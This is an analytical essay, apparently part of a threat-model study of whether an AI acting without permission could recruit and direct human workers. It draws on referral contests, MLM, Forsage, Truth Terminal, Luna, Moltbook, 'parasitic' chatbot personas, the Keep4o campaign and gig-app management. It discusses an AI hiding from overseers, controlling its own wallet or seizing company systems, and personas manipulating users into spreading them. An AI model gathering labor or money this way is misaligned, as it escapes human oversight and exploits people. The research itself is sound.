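| | The other person doesn't invite a friend | The other person invites a friend |
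|---|---|---|
| You don't invite a friend | $667 | $500 |
| You invite a friend | $750 | $600 |

Each person earns more by inviting, whatever the other does, so both invite, even though each would earn more if neither did. The recruiter benefits by getting five searchers for the price of three. The result also holds in larger groups, as long as no one person's chain includes more than half of all the recruits.

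The operation could cost MIT at most $40,000, or about $9 per recruit, and MIT owed nothing for a balloon that nobody found. Nearly all of the 4,400 recruits earned nothing. This is very cheap labor, but the recruits mostly just had to know about the contest and watch for balloons for one day.

The payment rule didn't remove the need to check the work, because many people sent in false locations. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Impossible by Conventional Means* that the fakes were caught by inspecting photographs manually and comparing each reporter's internet address with the balloon's supposed location. A finder could also exploit the rule by crediting the discovery to an invented friend, which would raise the finder's total payment from $2,000 to $3,000. With enough invented friends, the total approaches $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case, and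 suggest that the contest may have been too short for people to notice the loophole. A recruiter who used the same rule for months would probably attract the sort of people who open dozens of accounts to claim an airdrop.

MIT's recruits each brought in 0.80 others on average. An earlier promotion for an online newsletter, which also rewarded people for recommending it, did much worse. People who forwarded the offer invited about three friends each, but this led to an average of only 0.26 sign-ups each.

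MIT's chain could still have been growing fast when the contest ended, even though its recruits brought in an average of only 0.80 people each. Everyone in a finished chain has at most one inviter, so the number of invited people can't exceed the total number of people, and the average is below 1 even for a fast-growing chain. MIT's average was 0.80 mainly because 845 of its 4,400 recruits, about one in five, had signed up without an invitation from another recruit.

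Recruiting was also very uneven. Pickard and colleagues calculate a second average, 0.93, which leaves out starters who recruited nobody. Together, the two averages imply that about two-thirds of the 845 starters recruited no one. The largest tree (one starter and everyone who joined through them) had 602 people, and the deepest had 14 levels. Anyone copying MIT's approach can therefore expect most people not to pass the offer on, and would depend on a few very active recruiters who are hard to identify beforehand.

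### Later contests had more trouble

Rutherford and colleagues reviewed ten contests and campaigns of this kind from 2009 to 2018. A main lesson from four of them concerned misinformation or sabotage. In three, social media did not recruit enough people without help from newspapers and television, and in two, privacy worries kept people from joining.

A 2011 contest asked teams to piece together shredded documents. A team led by a member of the MIT group opened the puzzle to a crowd of volunteers, but attackers repeatedly wrecked what the volunteers had assembled, and the team never finished. The following year, the US State Department sponsored a hunt for five people in five cities on a single day. *Targeted Social Mobilisation in a Global Manhunt* (2013) reports that the winning team, which again used a recursive incentive, found three of them. Opponents had sabotaged its website and impersonated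 it on social media. An AI that recruited openly would face the same problem, because anyone could join, including people who wanted to sabotage the work.

A recruitment effort can attract enough people but in the wrong places. *Measuring and Predicting Speed of Social Mobilization* (2013) describes a contest to find five knights in British parks over a weekend, in which more than 30% of the participants whose location was known were outside the United Kingdom. These overseas participants could look for two of the knights, which the organizers had hidden in Google's online maps and satellite images, but for the other three they could only invite someone who lived nearby.

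Political divisions can also keep a referral chain from reaching some places. In 2017 a group at MIT tried to get voters in all 50 states to contact their representatives by having friends pass the request along. Rutherford and colleagues later simulated such a chain using data on Facebook friendships between US counties, starting with 1,000 Democrats in the Massachusetts county that includes Cambridge. The chain reached every state less often when people were less willing to join at the invitation of someone from the other party. Small Republican states were the hardest to reach, especially Wyoming. The chain worked better when it started in a state whose residents had friends all over the country.

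### What multi-level marketing pays

The balloon contest was over within days, but multi-level marketing companies have kept referral chains going for decades, mostly without paying wages. Their participants are usually independent contractors who work on commission.

Many people agree to these terms. About one US adult in 13 has been a distributor for such a company, according to *Earnings claims and disclaimers in multi level marketing*, and most participants are women. The industry's trade association counted 14.6 million US participants in 2022, but said 7.9 million of them had joined only to buy products at a discount.

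Participants in multi-level marketing generally earn very little. In *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements* (Hudson, Dickey and colleagues, 2024), US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff examined documents in which 70 companies reported what participants had received. Staff could calculate the share of participants who received nothing from only 27 of the documents. That share ranged from 3.6% to 90%, and it was more than half in 17 of them. Staff could also estimate how many participants received $1,000 or less in a year at 33 companies. They were a majority at 32 of those companies and at least three-quarters at 19.

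These figures mostly leave out expenses, such as joining fees, monthly product purchases and conference tickets, so many people with a small income presumably lost money. But nine of the 33 documents also leave out some or all of the profit from reselling products, which would understate some participants' earnings. The surveys that Hudson and colleagues cite are consistent with the companies' own numbers. Nearly half of the participants in a 2018 study by AARP, an organization for older Americans, reported losing money. Another 2018 survey, of 1,049 participants, found median earnings of 67 cents an hour before expenses.

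This is encouraging for a recruiter without money, because millions of people have signed up for work that pays most of them little or nothing, and many paid to do it. But they sell and recruit, mostly part-time and at hours they choose, rather than doing whatever the company needs. A company that asked them to inspect power lines every Tuesday would have to offer something other than sales commissions.

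Most of them don't seem to stay long, either. One company's disclosure lists how long people in each income band had been in the business:

| Income in 2022 | Share of participants | Months in the business |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 5 |
| $50–$250 | 10.8% | 7 |
| $500–$1,000 | 2.7% | 11 |
| $2,500–$5,000 | 0.7% | 19 |
| Over $200,000 | 0.012% | 101 |

This measures dropout only indirectly, because new members have had less time to earn anything and a fast-growing company always has many of them. The company's percentages also add up to less than 73%, with no explanation of who is missing. Still, if people who earned nothing tended to stay for years, the five-month figure would be higher. At a second company, people with no earnings had been in the business for 12 months on average, and those earning over $200,000 for 82 months.

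Markets run out of customers as well as recruits. In a 1975 case against the cosmetics company Koscot, whose recruiting pitch described 400,000 beauty advisers each earning more than $8,000 a year in commissions, an FTC judge calculated that this would have required $8.6 billion in annual sales. All companies selling such products together sold only $5.1 billion worth. The advisers could not all have succeeded, even if each had been an excellent salesperson.

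### Why people join and keep going

Multi-level marketing companies rely on existing participants to find new ones, so the invitation often comes from someone the newcomer already knows, which probably helps. Rutherford and colleagues draw the lesson from the knight contest that friends who resemble each other mobilize each other faster. An AI has no friends to invite, but its human recruits could pass the offer on to theirs.

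Some companies encourage participants to show the income documents to prospects, which makes the documents part of the recruiting. Hudson and colleagues found that most of the documents emphasized the high incomes of a few people and mentioned everyone else in small print or not at all. A prospect who sees only the high earners can't tell how many others tried. The success stories may still be real, because a large enough scheme always has some.

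Of the 70 documents, 64 also attribute income to qualities like hard work, diligence and leadership, or to skill and effort in general. One promises that "the harder you work, the more money you will earn." None explains how the company knows this. Participants who believe it may blame a bad year on too little effort and try harder, even when the real problem is that their town already has too many sellers.

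Participants can also earn ranks, with names like "diamond" and "executive president", that bring higher commissions and status. At some companies, they must meet their targets every pay period or drop to a lower rank. Purchases often count toward the target, so buying more products can be the easiest way to keep a rank. One former participant told the FTC they were instructed to attend weekly meetings and quarterly conferences, subscribe to the team's audio app and buy personal development books, all at their own expense. (People who write to a regulator are more likely than most to have a complaint.) The meetings and other activities presumably give people friends and a sense of belonging, which could keep them in the business even when the commissions alone wouldn't.

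An AI could copy most of this. It could invent ranks, congratulate people on reaching them, and send each discouraged member a message about a similar person who had succeeded. It is unclear from the MLM evidence whether those messages would work as well as a weekly meeting with friends.

### Forsage: a pyramid scheme run by code

Forsage came closer than any ordinary MLM company to automating the whole business. It started on Ethereum in January 2020 and had no product. A smart contract registered newcomers, recorded who had recruited whom and immediately passed each newcomer's money to earlier participants. For much of that summer, it was the second most used contract on Ethereum.

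In *Forsage*, Kell, Yousaf and colleagues (2021) could follow every payment because the blockchain is public. Joining cost at least 0.05 ether (Ethereum's currency), or roughly $16 at the average price during the study, split equally between two parallel payment systems. To recover their money, participants had to recruit three people in the first system and six in the second. After that, they earned nothing more at that level until they bought the next one, which cost twice as much. Each system had 12 levels, and buying all 12 in just one system cost more than 102 ether, or about $32,000.

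If a participant hadn't bought the next level, the contract skipped that person and paid somebody higher up. The contract's owner had every level for free and could never be skipped. YouTube promoters told viewers they could earn without recruiting anyone, because money sometimes spilled over from other people's recruits. Spillover occurred in 1.08% of transactions.

By January 2021, 1.04 million addresses had taken part, though some people may have used several. Only 11.8% had made a profit, and the rest had lost about a third of an ether each on average. The most common result was a loss close to the price of joining, which suggests that many people paid once and got nothing back. The top 1,000 addresses made half of all the profits. Losers lost about 40,000 ether more than winners gained, and nearly all of the difference probably went on fees for using Ethereum.

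Since each newcomer has only one recruiter, no more than a third of participants could have had three recruits. Forsage fell below even this limit because so much of the money went to a few people at the top. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Vladimir Okhotnikov et al* describes a similar pattern, in which more than half of investors in the Ethereum program never received a payment.

Kell and colleagues also counted when the participants' accounts first became active, which gives a good picture of the scheme spreading and stalling:

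| Month in 2020 | New accounts per day |
|---|---|
| April | 1,659 |
| May | 3,653 |
| June | 8,272 |
| July | 10,798 |
| August | 4,987 |

The number more than doubled in May and again in June, rose by less than a third in July and halved in August. A shortage of willing newcomers would produce this curve, but it may not be the only cause. An imitation of Forsage appeared on another blockchain, Tron, in late July, and an official Tron version followed in September. When the founders launched another version on Ethereum the following January, 97.5% of its first 17,560 users had been in the original, but these returning users were fewer than 2% of the original's users.

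### How much of the recruiting did the code do?

The contract handled the bookkeeping and payments without an office or a payroll department. It also helped persuade people, because promoters pointed to its public code as proof that Forsage could not be a scam. Hardly anyone could have checked, since a professional engineer needed weeks to understand the code. The founders didn't publish the source code for a later version, and US prosecutors allege that this version secretly diverted investors' money to them.

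Nearly everyone who joined Forsage seems to have come in through another participant, though this would include anyone who followed a link under a stranger's video. Newcomers without a recruiter's code were assigned to the contract's owner, who was the recorded recruiter of only about 9,220 others, or less than 1% of all addresses. Kell and colleagues found 131 Facebook groups with 403,029 members, and 49 Telegram channels with 285,788. There were also chat groups in about a dozen languages and online courses in multi-level marketing. Of the ten most-watched English-language videos, five explained to beginners what a smart contract is, and only one warned that Forsage was a scam.

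Forsage's founders organized some of the promotion. The SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, charged 11 people over the scheme, which it said had raised more than $300 million from millions of investors. Those charged included the four founders, three American promoters they had engaged to endorse Forsage, and several members of a promotional group called the Crypto Crusaders, who worked from at least five states. The founders also face criminal charges. One pleaded not guilty in May 2026, while the other three were still at large, according to The Block's *Alleged Forsage co-founder extradited from Thailand, pleads not guilty* (2026).

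Forsage is therefore weak evidence that a payment rule can recruit people by itself, but fairly good evidence that it can motivate promoters to recruit them. The promoters had to make videos, answer beginners' questions and keep chat groups active, and AI agents could now do much of that work. Even in 2020, a detection tool classed about 47% of the tweets about Forsage as coming from likely bots. Better promotion might well have brought in more people, and sooner, but the last to join would still have needed three recruits each to get their money back.

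## AI characters that gathered followers and money

In Forsage, people did most of the promoting and a program handled the money. In 2024, the attraction was a chatbot called Truth Terminal, whose account on the social network X posted jokes, obscenities and musings about existence. It became famous that October as the first AI millionaire. Some onlookers thought it resembled the start of an AI catastrophe, in which a program charms strangers into giving it money and acting on its behalf. If the program had really done this, it would be important evidence that recruitment is easy.

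### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, created Truth Terminal. Ayrey had earlier set two copies of the AI model Claude talking to each other and told them to explore without limits. According to Unchained, they came up with a mock religion based on "goatse", a notorious obscene image from the early web. In April 2024 Ayrey published a paper on such AI-made religions, drafted with Claude's help. Ayrey also used the paper in training Truth Terminal, a modified version of Llama, a language model that anyone can download. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey gave the bot limited autonomy to post.

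Helm reported in The Information that the bot had only a few dozen followers at first. Then Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, began following, joking with and flattering it. When Andreessen suggested a grant, the bot replied with a list of what it could use. According to the Daily Dot, the list included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. On July 9 Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. DL News reported that Ayrey had created the wallet that received it, and Andreessen later called the money a no-strings research grant to the bot and to Ayrey.

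The bot had also suggested a token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. Users responded by "farming" interactions, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*. They behaved like airdrop hunters, though nobody had promised them an airdrop. Their enthusiasm steadily faded over the following months as no token appeared.

On October 10 the bot posted that "Goatseus Maximus" would fulfill an ancient prophecy. A few hours later someone created a token called GOAT on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can make one. GOAT was a memecoin, a token that carries no claim on income or use and whose price depends on attention. Ayrey told the bot that it had apparently goaded traders into making a coin, and the bot endorsed the coin. Two days later the bot's wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT. Other people sent the bot their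 own memecoins, hoping it would mention the coins and push up their prices.

GOAT started with a market value of $5,000. According to The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches*, the token had about 20,000 holders and a market value of $346 million by October 16, and its value passed $725 million within two weeks of launch. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (Lazar, 2024) recounts that the bot became a millionaire on October 20. The token's value topped $1 billion in November, but a year later it had fallen more than 90% from that level.

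These totals are far more than anyone could have spent. When GOAT was nominally worth $268 million, its two busiest trading pools held a total of about $5.6 million. A standard pool holds equal values of two currencies, so only about $2.8 million of this was in other currencies. The pool sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant, so someone who sells *k* tokens into a pool of *x* tokens and *y* dollars receives *yk* / (*x* + *k*) dollars. The bot's tokens were worth $526,000 on paper, but selling them all at once into those two pools would have raised about $440,000 and pushed the price down by nearly 30%.

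### Who did what

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) called the popular account, in which an AI raised funds, launched a currency and grew rich, a "fake news story". Ayrey had said that the bot operated semi-autonomously and often relied on human discretion, and that neither he nor the bot had created GOAT. He approved the bot's posts, could change its code and could shut it down at any moment.

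| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Inventing the mock religion | Two copies of Claude, in a conversation that Ayrey set up |
| Bringing the bot an audience | Largely Andreessen |
| Asking for money | The bot, in posts that Ayrey approved |
| Opening the bitcoin wallet | Ayrey |
| Creating GOAT | An anonymous person |
| Telling the bot about GOAT | Ayrey |
| Endorsing GOAT | The bot, again with Ayrey's approval |
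| Putting GOAT in the bot's wallet | Other people, free of charge |
| Pushing up the price | Thousands of traders |

The bot therefore had a principal throughout, who could see everything it did. It was also useful to other people. Ayrey got funding and an audience for an art project, and traders got a mascot for a coin they hoped to sell at a profit. Andreessen, who owned no GOAT, got a good story, which he told on a podcast with his business partner, Horowitz (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, *Truth Terminal*). The Defiant suggested that Andreessen's comments might have caused one of the token's jumps. If so, a famous investor's comments raised the price more than another post by the bot would have.

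Nobody designed Truth Terminal to raise money, and the model behind it was far weaker than current ones. It had no plan, but it ended up with tokens worth half a million dollars within a week of GOAT's launch. It is reasonable to infer that a capable agent with a plan might raise much more. However, thousands of people were trying to make memecoins famous at the time, and nearly all of them failed. We know about Truth Terminal because it succeeded, so we can't infer much from it about the next bot's odds.

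The case also provides little evidence about labor. The bot never tried to hire anybody. Its followers bought a token, talked about it and made jokes, and they might have done the same for another token that week.

### Luna, an agent that paid its fans

Luna, an animated pop singer run by AI, came closer to being an employer. It was the first agent on Virtuals Protocol, a platform that gives each AI agent its own token. According to Bankless, Luna's goal was to reach 100,000 followers on X. It had a cryptocurrency wallet, with some safety restrictions, which it could use to tip people, buy advertising and pay another agent to make pictures. It also kept a log of its successes and failures, similar to how Maxwell's imagined storage program would have tested graphic designs and kept the ones that worked.

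Luna once paid a fan $1,000 for consistently liking, reposting and replying to its posts. Four Pillars describes another campaign in which Luna sent its LUNA token to people who put their cryptocurrency wallet address in their profiles.

An agent can run this kind of job from start to finish. It can reach people through its own posts, and the instructions fit in one sentence. Checking is easy too, because software can read a profile or count replies at almost no cost. But the agent can do it only because the task is so small. A person can add a wallet address in a minute, and so can a script that controls 500 accounts. The $1,000 was a gift to one enthusiast who had been posting anyway, and the same money would have paid 200 people $5 each to photograph a building. (Somebody would then have had to look at the photographs.)

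By January 2025 Luna had more than 50,000 followers on X, about half its target, and 950,000 on TikTok, according to an interview by When Shift Happens (2025). These figures don't show how many people followed Luna for the money. An animated singer can attract an audience without paying anyone, and Luna's audience was far larger on the short-video site TikTok than on X, where it handed out tokens. By April 2026 all the LUNA tokens in existence were worth $6.24 million, according to Zerion's *Luna by Virtuals (LUNA)*.

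Virtuals had given Luna the ability to trade and distribute tokens. It had a clear interest in the payments, since each one advertised the platform as well as the singer. Few people doubted that an authorized agent could pay people for small online favors, as Luna did, but it remains unclear whether they would do harder work for tokens.

### Crustafarianism and its preachers

In early 2026 an AI agent seemed to gather a following without paying anyone. An agent named Clawd Clawderberg helped Matt Schlicht, the founder of Moltbook, build the new social network, where only AI agents were supposed to post while people watched. Five days after Schlicht began, the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents as users, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

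Within about a day of Moltbook's launch, an agent there had founded Crustafarianism, a religion named after crustaceans that treated an agent's loss of memory between sessions as a kind of molting. The agent's owner posted that it had written the theology, built a website and begun to preach while the owner slept. By morning the religion had 64 "prophets", ForkLog reported, and other agents were adding verses to its scriptures.

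All 64 prophets were AI agents. Language models readily take up whatever role a conversation suggests, so it is not hard to persuade one to join a game that another has started. The fact that these agents joined is almost no evidence about whether people would.

The numbers are also doubtful. The security company Wiz examined the site's exposed database in *Hacking Moltbook* and found only 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. At that ratio, one person could have owned all of the prophets. Nothing stopped an owner from registering millions of agents or from posting as an agent. Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, found that several of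 the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

Crustafarianism was tiny even by Moltbook's standards, and very little of the activity measured on the site resembled that of a congregation. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang et al., 2026) studied 27,269 agents and found that Crustafarianism's forum had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, about one agent in 500. The most popular post in the data, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 per agent studied. The paper classed 88.8% of comments as shallow. *Autoreflection* (2026), which examined different posts, also cites the paper's finding that reciprocity, roughly how often attention between two agents went both ways, was only 4.1%.

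The religion reached a few people. Press reports said that Memeothy, an agent credited with founding it, had hired humans to preach in San Francisco. If true, this would be a striking case of an AI sending people onto the streets to spread its own idea.

Eva Wolfangel, a reporter for the German newspaper Die Zeit, spoke to three people who had publicly said that Memeothy hired them. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, summarizes Wolfangel's findings. All three people had contacted the bot themselves and made their arrangements in private messages on X, not through RentAHuman, the marketplace credited with the hires. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy, the reply came more than a week later, with a proposal to move to X because of "technical problems". An AI agent can answer in seconds, so the delay suggests that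 a person was involved, though an agent that its owner rarely switched on would also be slow.

Futurism reported similar doubts about Lobsty Klawfman, another agent that had supposedly hired someone. The agent had human handlers, and jobs of this kind looked like marketing stunts.

Memeothy's three helpers support one part of the case for easy recruitment. A well-known character doesn't have to search for workers, because some people will offer to help, perhaps for the fun of saying that an AI hired them. But that appeal depends on novelty, so it would fade as working for an AI became common. It also depends on publicity, so it would suit an agent trying to start a religion much better than one trying to hide.

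### Devotion without pay

People who stay with a chatbot because they love it may be more useful recruits than people who come for a token, since they have no token price to watch. The best-known description of them is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez investigated what AIs were doing with users who had apparently lost touch with reality, and looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit.

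Lopez found that psychosis was the exception. More often, a chatbot took on a character, or persona, over a long conversation and persuaded its user to promote certain interests, such as "awakening" more personas. Lopez called these characters "Spiral Personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals. Users posted the chatbots' writings on Reddit and shared "seeds", texts meant to bring out a similar character when another person pasted them into a chatbot. Lopez judged many cases fairly harmless but most parasitic.

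This is a kind of recruitment, though no company seems to have planned it. People spent unpaid time spreading AI-written text that included requests for readers to spread it too.

Calling it parasitism implies that the persona gains at the user's expense. One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the post left out the users' perspective. The personas said they were sentient and deserved rights, so users who believed them might have felt like aid workers helping a vulnerable population. The reader would call this misguided altruism rather than parasitism. The difference matters to a recruiter because people who think they are helping someone may put up with boredom, ridicule and expense for longer than people who expect a profit, but they may also leave more quickly if they come to doubt that there is anyone to help.

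*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that the talk of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive and asks what the idea would predict. An obvious quantity to measure is the average number of new users each user brings in, which governs any referral chain, but nobody has measured it for these personas. Without it, we can't tell whether the personas were spreading from person to person or whether many people were separately getting similar characters from the same few chatbots.

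The evidence has other limits. Lopez searched for striking cases, so the search can't show how common they were, and an account that looked like a possible case may not have been one. One person can run several accounts, as the airdrop hunters did. It's also unclear how much of a user's posts the user wrote, believed or meant as fiction. Even if several thousand people were involved, they would be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions who used chatbots in 2025.

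The campaign to keep GPT-4o had a clearer aim. Many users had grown attached to this OpenAI model, which had a warm, flattering manner. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested online, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests under the slogan "Keep4o". Campaigners wrote posts, signed petitions and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. It is unclear how many people took part, since hashtag and petition figures are totals of posts and signatures rather than people.

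Some accounts of the campaign make much stronger claims. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, says that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words, and that the model created a religion to propagate itself through people. The first claim is serious and needs much firmer evidence than an essay. The second goes beyond what Lopez found. Text that urges readers to copy it can spread widely without any plan behind it, as chain letters do.

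A simpler explanation for most of the campaign is that people wanted to keep a product they liked, which had comforted some of them through a bad year. According to the same essay, people who tested an especially flattering version of GPT-4o came back more often. If that is right, flattery helps with retention, which is a recruiter's hardest job when the pay is low. But these users came back for the model's attention, which doesn't show that they would come back to work for it.

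### An audience is not yet a workforce

AI characters have gotten people to pay attention, speculate and post. GOAT did this with about 20,000 people in under a week. The only followers in these cases who did physical work under instruction were Memeothy's few preachers, and their employer may have been human. None of the characters got a group of people to do a dull job week after week.

As far as anyone has reported, nobody asked the followers to do any work, so their not doing it doesn't mean they refused. If one in 100 of GOAT's early holders had agreed to photograph a building for Truth Terminal, that would have been 200 people, enough for a small job that could be done anywhere. But the holders were scattered around the world, so there would probably have been nobody to do a job in one particular town, and there is no reason to expect many electricians among memecoin traders.

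The devoted users were not all following the same leader. Each talked to a persona in a separate conversation, and those personas had no common plan and no way to send all of their users to one place at the same time. A company that runs a chatbot could message all its users at once, and perhaps so could an AI that had taken control of the company's systems. It is unknown whether users would do what the message asked. Someone who spends an evening posting a persona's poems might be unwilling to drive to a warehouse, or might be very happy to be given a task.

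Hype is a more dependable source of labor when it is turned into cash to pay workers. The $440,000 that Truth Terminal's GOAT token could have raised would have paid for 88,000 photographs at $5 each, from people who had never heard of the bot. To pay workers this way, an agent acting without permission would need to control its own wallet and sell before the crowd lost interest, whereas Truth Terminal relied on Ayrey for both.

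## Gig work: how software already directs millions of people

An agent with enough cash to pay workers would still have to direct them. Ride and delivery apps have used software to do this for more than a decade. In the second quarter of 2026, a record 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion through Uber, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026). That is about $190 a week each before expenses, so many of them must work only a few hours. Secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) reports 4.1 billion trips in the next quarter, or about 45 million a day. Google lists Uber as having roughly 35,000 employees, one for every 290 drivers and couriers, which is far too few to assign that many trips themselves.

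### One shift behind the wheel

Two field studies from the apps' early years describe how the software directs drivers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 US cities and coined the term "algorithmic management". Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, followed Uber drivers' online forums for nine months and interviewed seven drivers. Drivers who post in forums may have more complaints than most. Some of the rules have since changed (many US drivers now see the fare and destination before they accept a trip, for example), but the sequence of a shift is much the same.

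In September 2015, drivers in Savannah, Georgia, passed a background check and watched some short training videos before switching on the ride-hailing app. When somebody requested a ride, the software picked a driver, usually the closest, who had about 15 seconds to accept. The screen showed where the passenger was but not the destination. The driver could refuse only by letting the time run out, and each refusal lowered the driver's acceptance rate.

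The app also sets the price. On a minimum fare of $5, Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, which left the driver with at most $3.20 before gas and other expenses. When passengers outnumbered drivers in part of the city, the app raised the price there ("surge pricing") and colored that area on the map to attract more drivers.

The app recorded the route during the trip, and Uber could cut the fare if the passenger complained about a detour. One driver near Austin lost about half of a fare this way. He got it back by sending Uber his dashboard video of the passenger, who was very drunk, giving him turn-by-turn directions. Staff handled such disputes then, but in English-speaking markets Uber now has an AI agent that can reconstruct a trip from GPS data and settle some disputes by itself.

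After each trip, the passenger rated the driver from one to five stars. Drivers needed an average of around 4.6 over their last 500 rated trips. If all the other ratings were five stars, it would take more than 50 one-star ratings to fall below that average. But some drivers received deactivation notices based on their last 25 trips, over which three one-star ratings would be enough to fall below it.

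Some drivers could also earn a guaranteed hourly rate, such as $22. To qualify, they typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and keep their rating high. A driver who met those conditions was in effect working a scheduled shift. Drivers who tried to stop for the day might see the message "Are you sure you want to go offline?", followed by a notice that demand was very high.

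Uber penalized poor ratings and too many refusals or cancellations with deactivation, which meant suspension or permanent removal from the app. Drivers who objected had to email support staff, some of them contractors in the Philippines. The replies were so formulaic that some drivers called the staff "Uber's robots" and wrote "escalate to manager" in their messages.

| Step | What the software decides | What people do |
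|---|---|---|
| Offer | Which driver gets the request | The driver accepts or lets it lapse |
| Price | The fare for each trip, including any surge | Managers set the basic rates and Uber's cut |
| Route | Suggests and records it, and now settles some disputes | The driver drives, and support staff take the other disputes |
| Rating | The driver's average | Passengers judge the service |
| Bonus target | Whether the driver has met the conditions | Managers decide how much to spend on bonuses |
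| Deactivation | Which drivers have fallen below the threshold | Support staff review cases and answer appeals |

The software does less of the supervising than it seems to, because passengers check the quality of every trip for free. Some experienced drivers also earned extra money by recruiting, screening and training newcomers. Uber's staff do much of the work that comes up once per city or country. In the second quarter of 2026, Uber launched in more than 100 new cities, said its spending on insurance reform in California had produced a new law, and moved money from attracting passengers to attracting drivers in Brazil, where it was short of motorcycle drivers.

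### How many people work this way

Nobody has an accurate worldwide count of platform workers, because labor force surveys, the best source of employment figures, don't capture platform work properly and most platforms don't publish how many active workers they have. WIEGO's *What You Need to Know About the Gig Economy and Platform Workers* cites the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, for both reasons.

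The best-known estimate, from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), is that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, describes this work as freelancing and micro-tasks. The estimate leaves out drivers and couriers, but Dragstra (2026) overlooks this in *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* and gives the same range for platform workers in general.

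The two ends of the range come from different methods. Researchers estimated the lower figure, which counts registered workers and leaves out China, from platforms' websites and web traffic. The higher figure, 435 million, comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes people who do only an hour or two of gig work a week. About 132.5 million of the 435 million are "main" gig workers, whom the World Bank defines as people who earn more than a quarter of their income from at least 20 hours of gig work a week, or more than half from 10 to 19 hours. Counting only main gig workers would bring the higher estimate below the lower one.

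The count also depends on the period it covers. Chicago Booth describes a study of JPMorgan Chase checking accounts in which 1.6% received money from a platform in the first quarter of 2018, but 4.5% had done so at some point in the past year. These figures include people renting out rooms on Airbnb, which some studies wouldn't count as work. Adding up the platforms' own figures would count some people twice, since 11 of the 21 drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed worked for both Uber and Lyft.

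For physical work, the largest numbers come from China. *China to enhance gig workers' welfare* (Wang, 2026) cites official estimates that 84 million people there are in "new forms of employment" such as delivery and ride-hailing. Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China’s push for ‘flexible work’ masks surging unemployment* cites a Chinese university's count of 37.2 million ride-hailing drivers and 15.9 million food couriers. Growth may have slowed, since Caixin Global (2026) reported that the number of ride-hailing drivers fell in 2025 and the number of couriers rose only 3% to 6%. In the European Union, surveys cited by Eurofound, an EU research agency, put platform work of all kinds at 2% to 5% of employment, or very roughly 4 to 10 million people.

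Uber doesn't operate in China, so adding its 10.2 million workers to the Chinese drivers and food couriers gives a total of about 63 million. The Chinese figures may include many people who registered but hardly ever drive. Even so, software probably assigns physical work to tens of millions of people, about as many as Timothy Lee thought an AI would need. But Lee was thinking of miners and cable splicers, not drivers and couriers.

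### Where the control gives out

Timothy Lee also doubted that people would let a machine tell them exactly what to do. Millions of drivers take their next job from an app, but they decide when to start and stop, and how to drive. In a survey that Uber commissioned, 85% of drivers said flexibility was a major reason for doing the work. Some online workers accept closer control. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a European survey in which three-quarters of online workers reported constant time tracking and half said the platform monitored their screens.

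The apps were much better at assigning single trips than at moving drivers around a city. More than half of the drivers in the study by Lee and colleagues ignored surge pricing, often because the higher price ended before they could get there. Drivers were more cooperative when an assignment made sense to them. One went 17 miles to collect a passenger because he could tell he was the nearest driver. Another turned down a pickup ten minutes away because the map showed three drivers who were much closer. A current AI agent could explain every assignment and answer questions about it, which might reduce such refusals, though an agent with something to hide would have to make up some of the explanations.

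Drivers also learned to get around the software. Some who wanted a break while on an hourly guarantee parked among other drivers' cars so that requests would go to someone else. One worked out that Lyft's search area widened the longer he waited, so he kept switching the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant passengers. The European Labour Authority describes undeclared workers sharing a rented account, so three couriers may be working where the platform has registered only one. It also describes workers and clients who meet through a platform and then make their deals outside it.

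Workers can coordinate too. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together for a minute or two. When the software registered a shortage and raised the price, the drivers logged back in. Open strikes have mostly been short. Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026) reports that hundreds of Mexican app workers stopped work for two hours on May 15, 2026, over pay and deactivations. To Vima's *Greek Food Delivery Workers Stage Four-Hour Strike* (2026) describes a four-hour stoppage in Athens in October that 14 unions joined.

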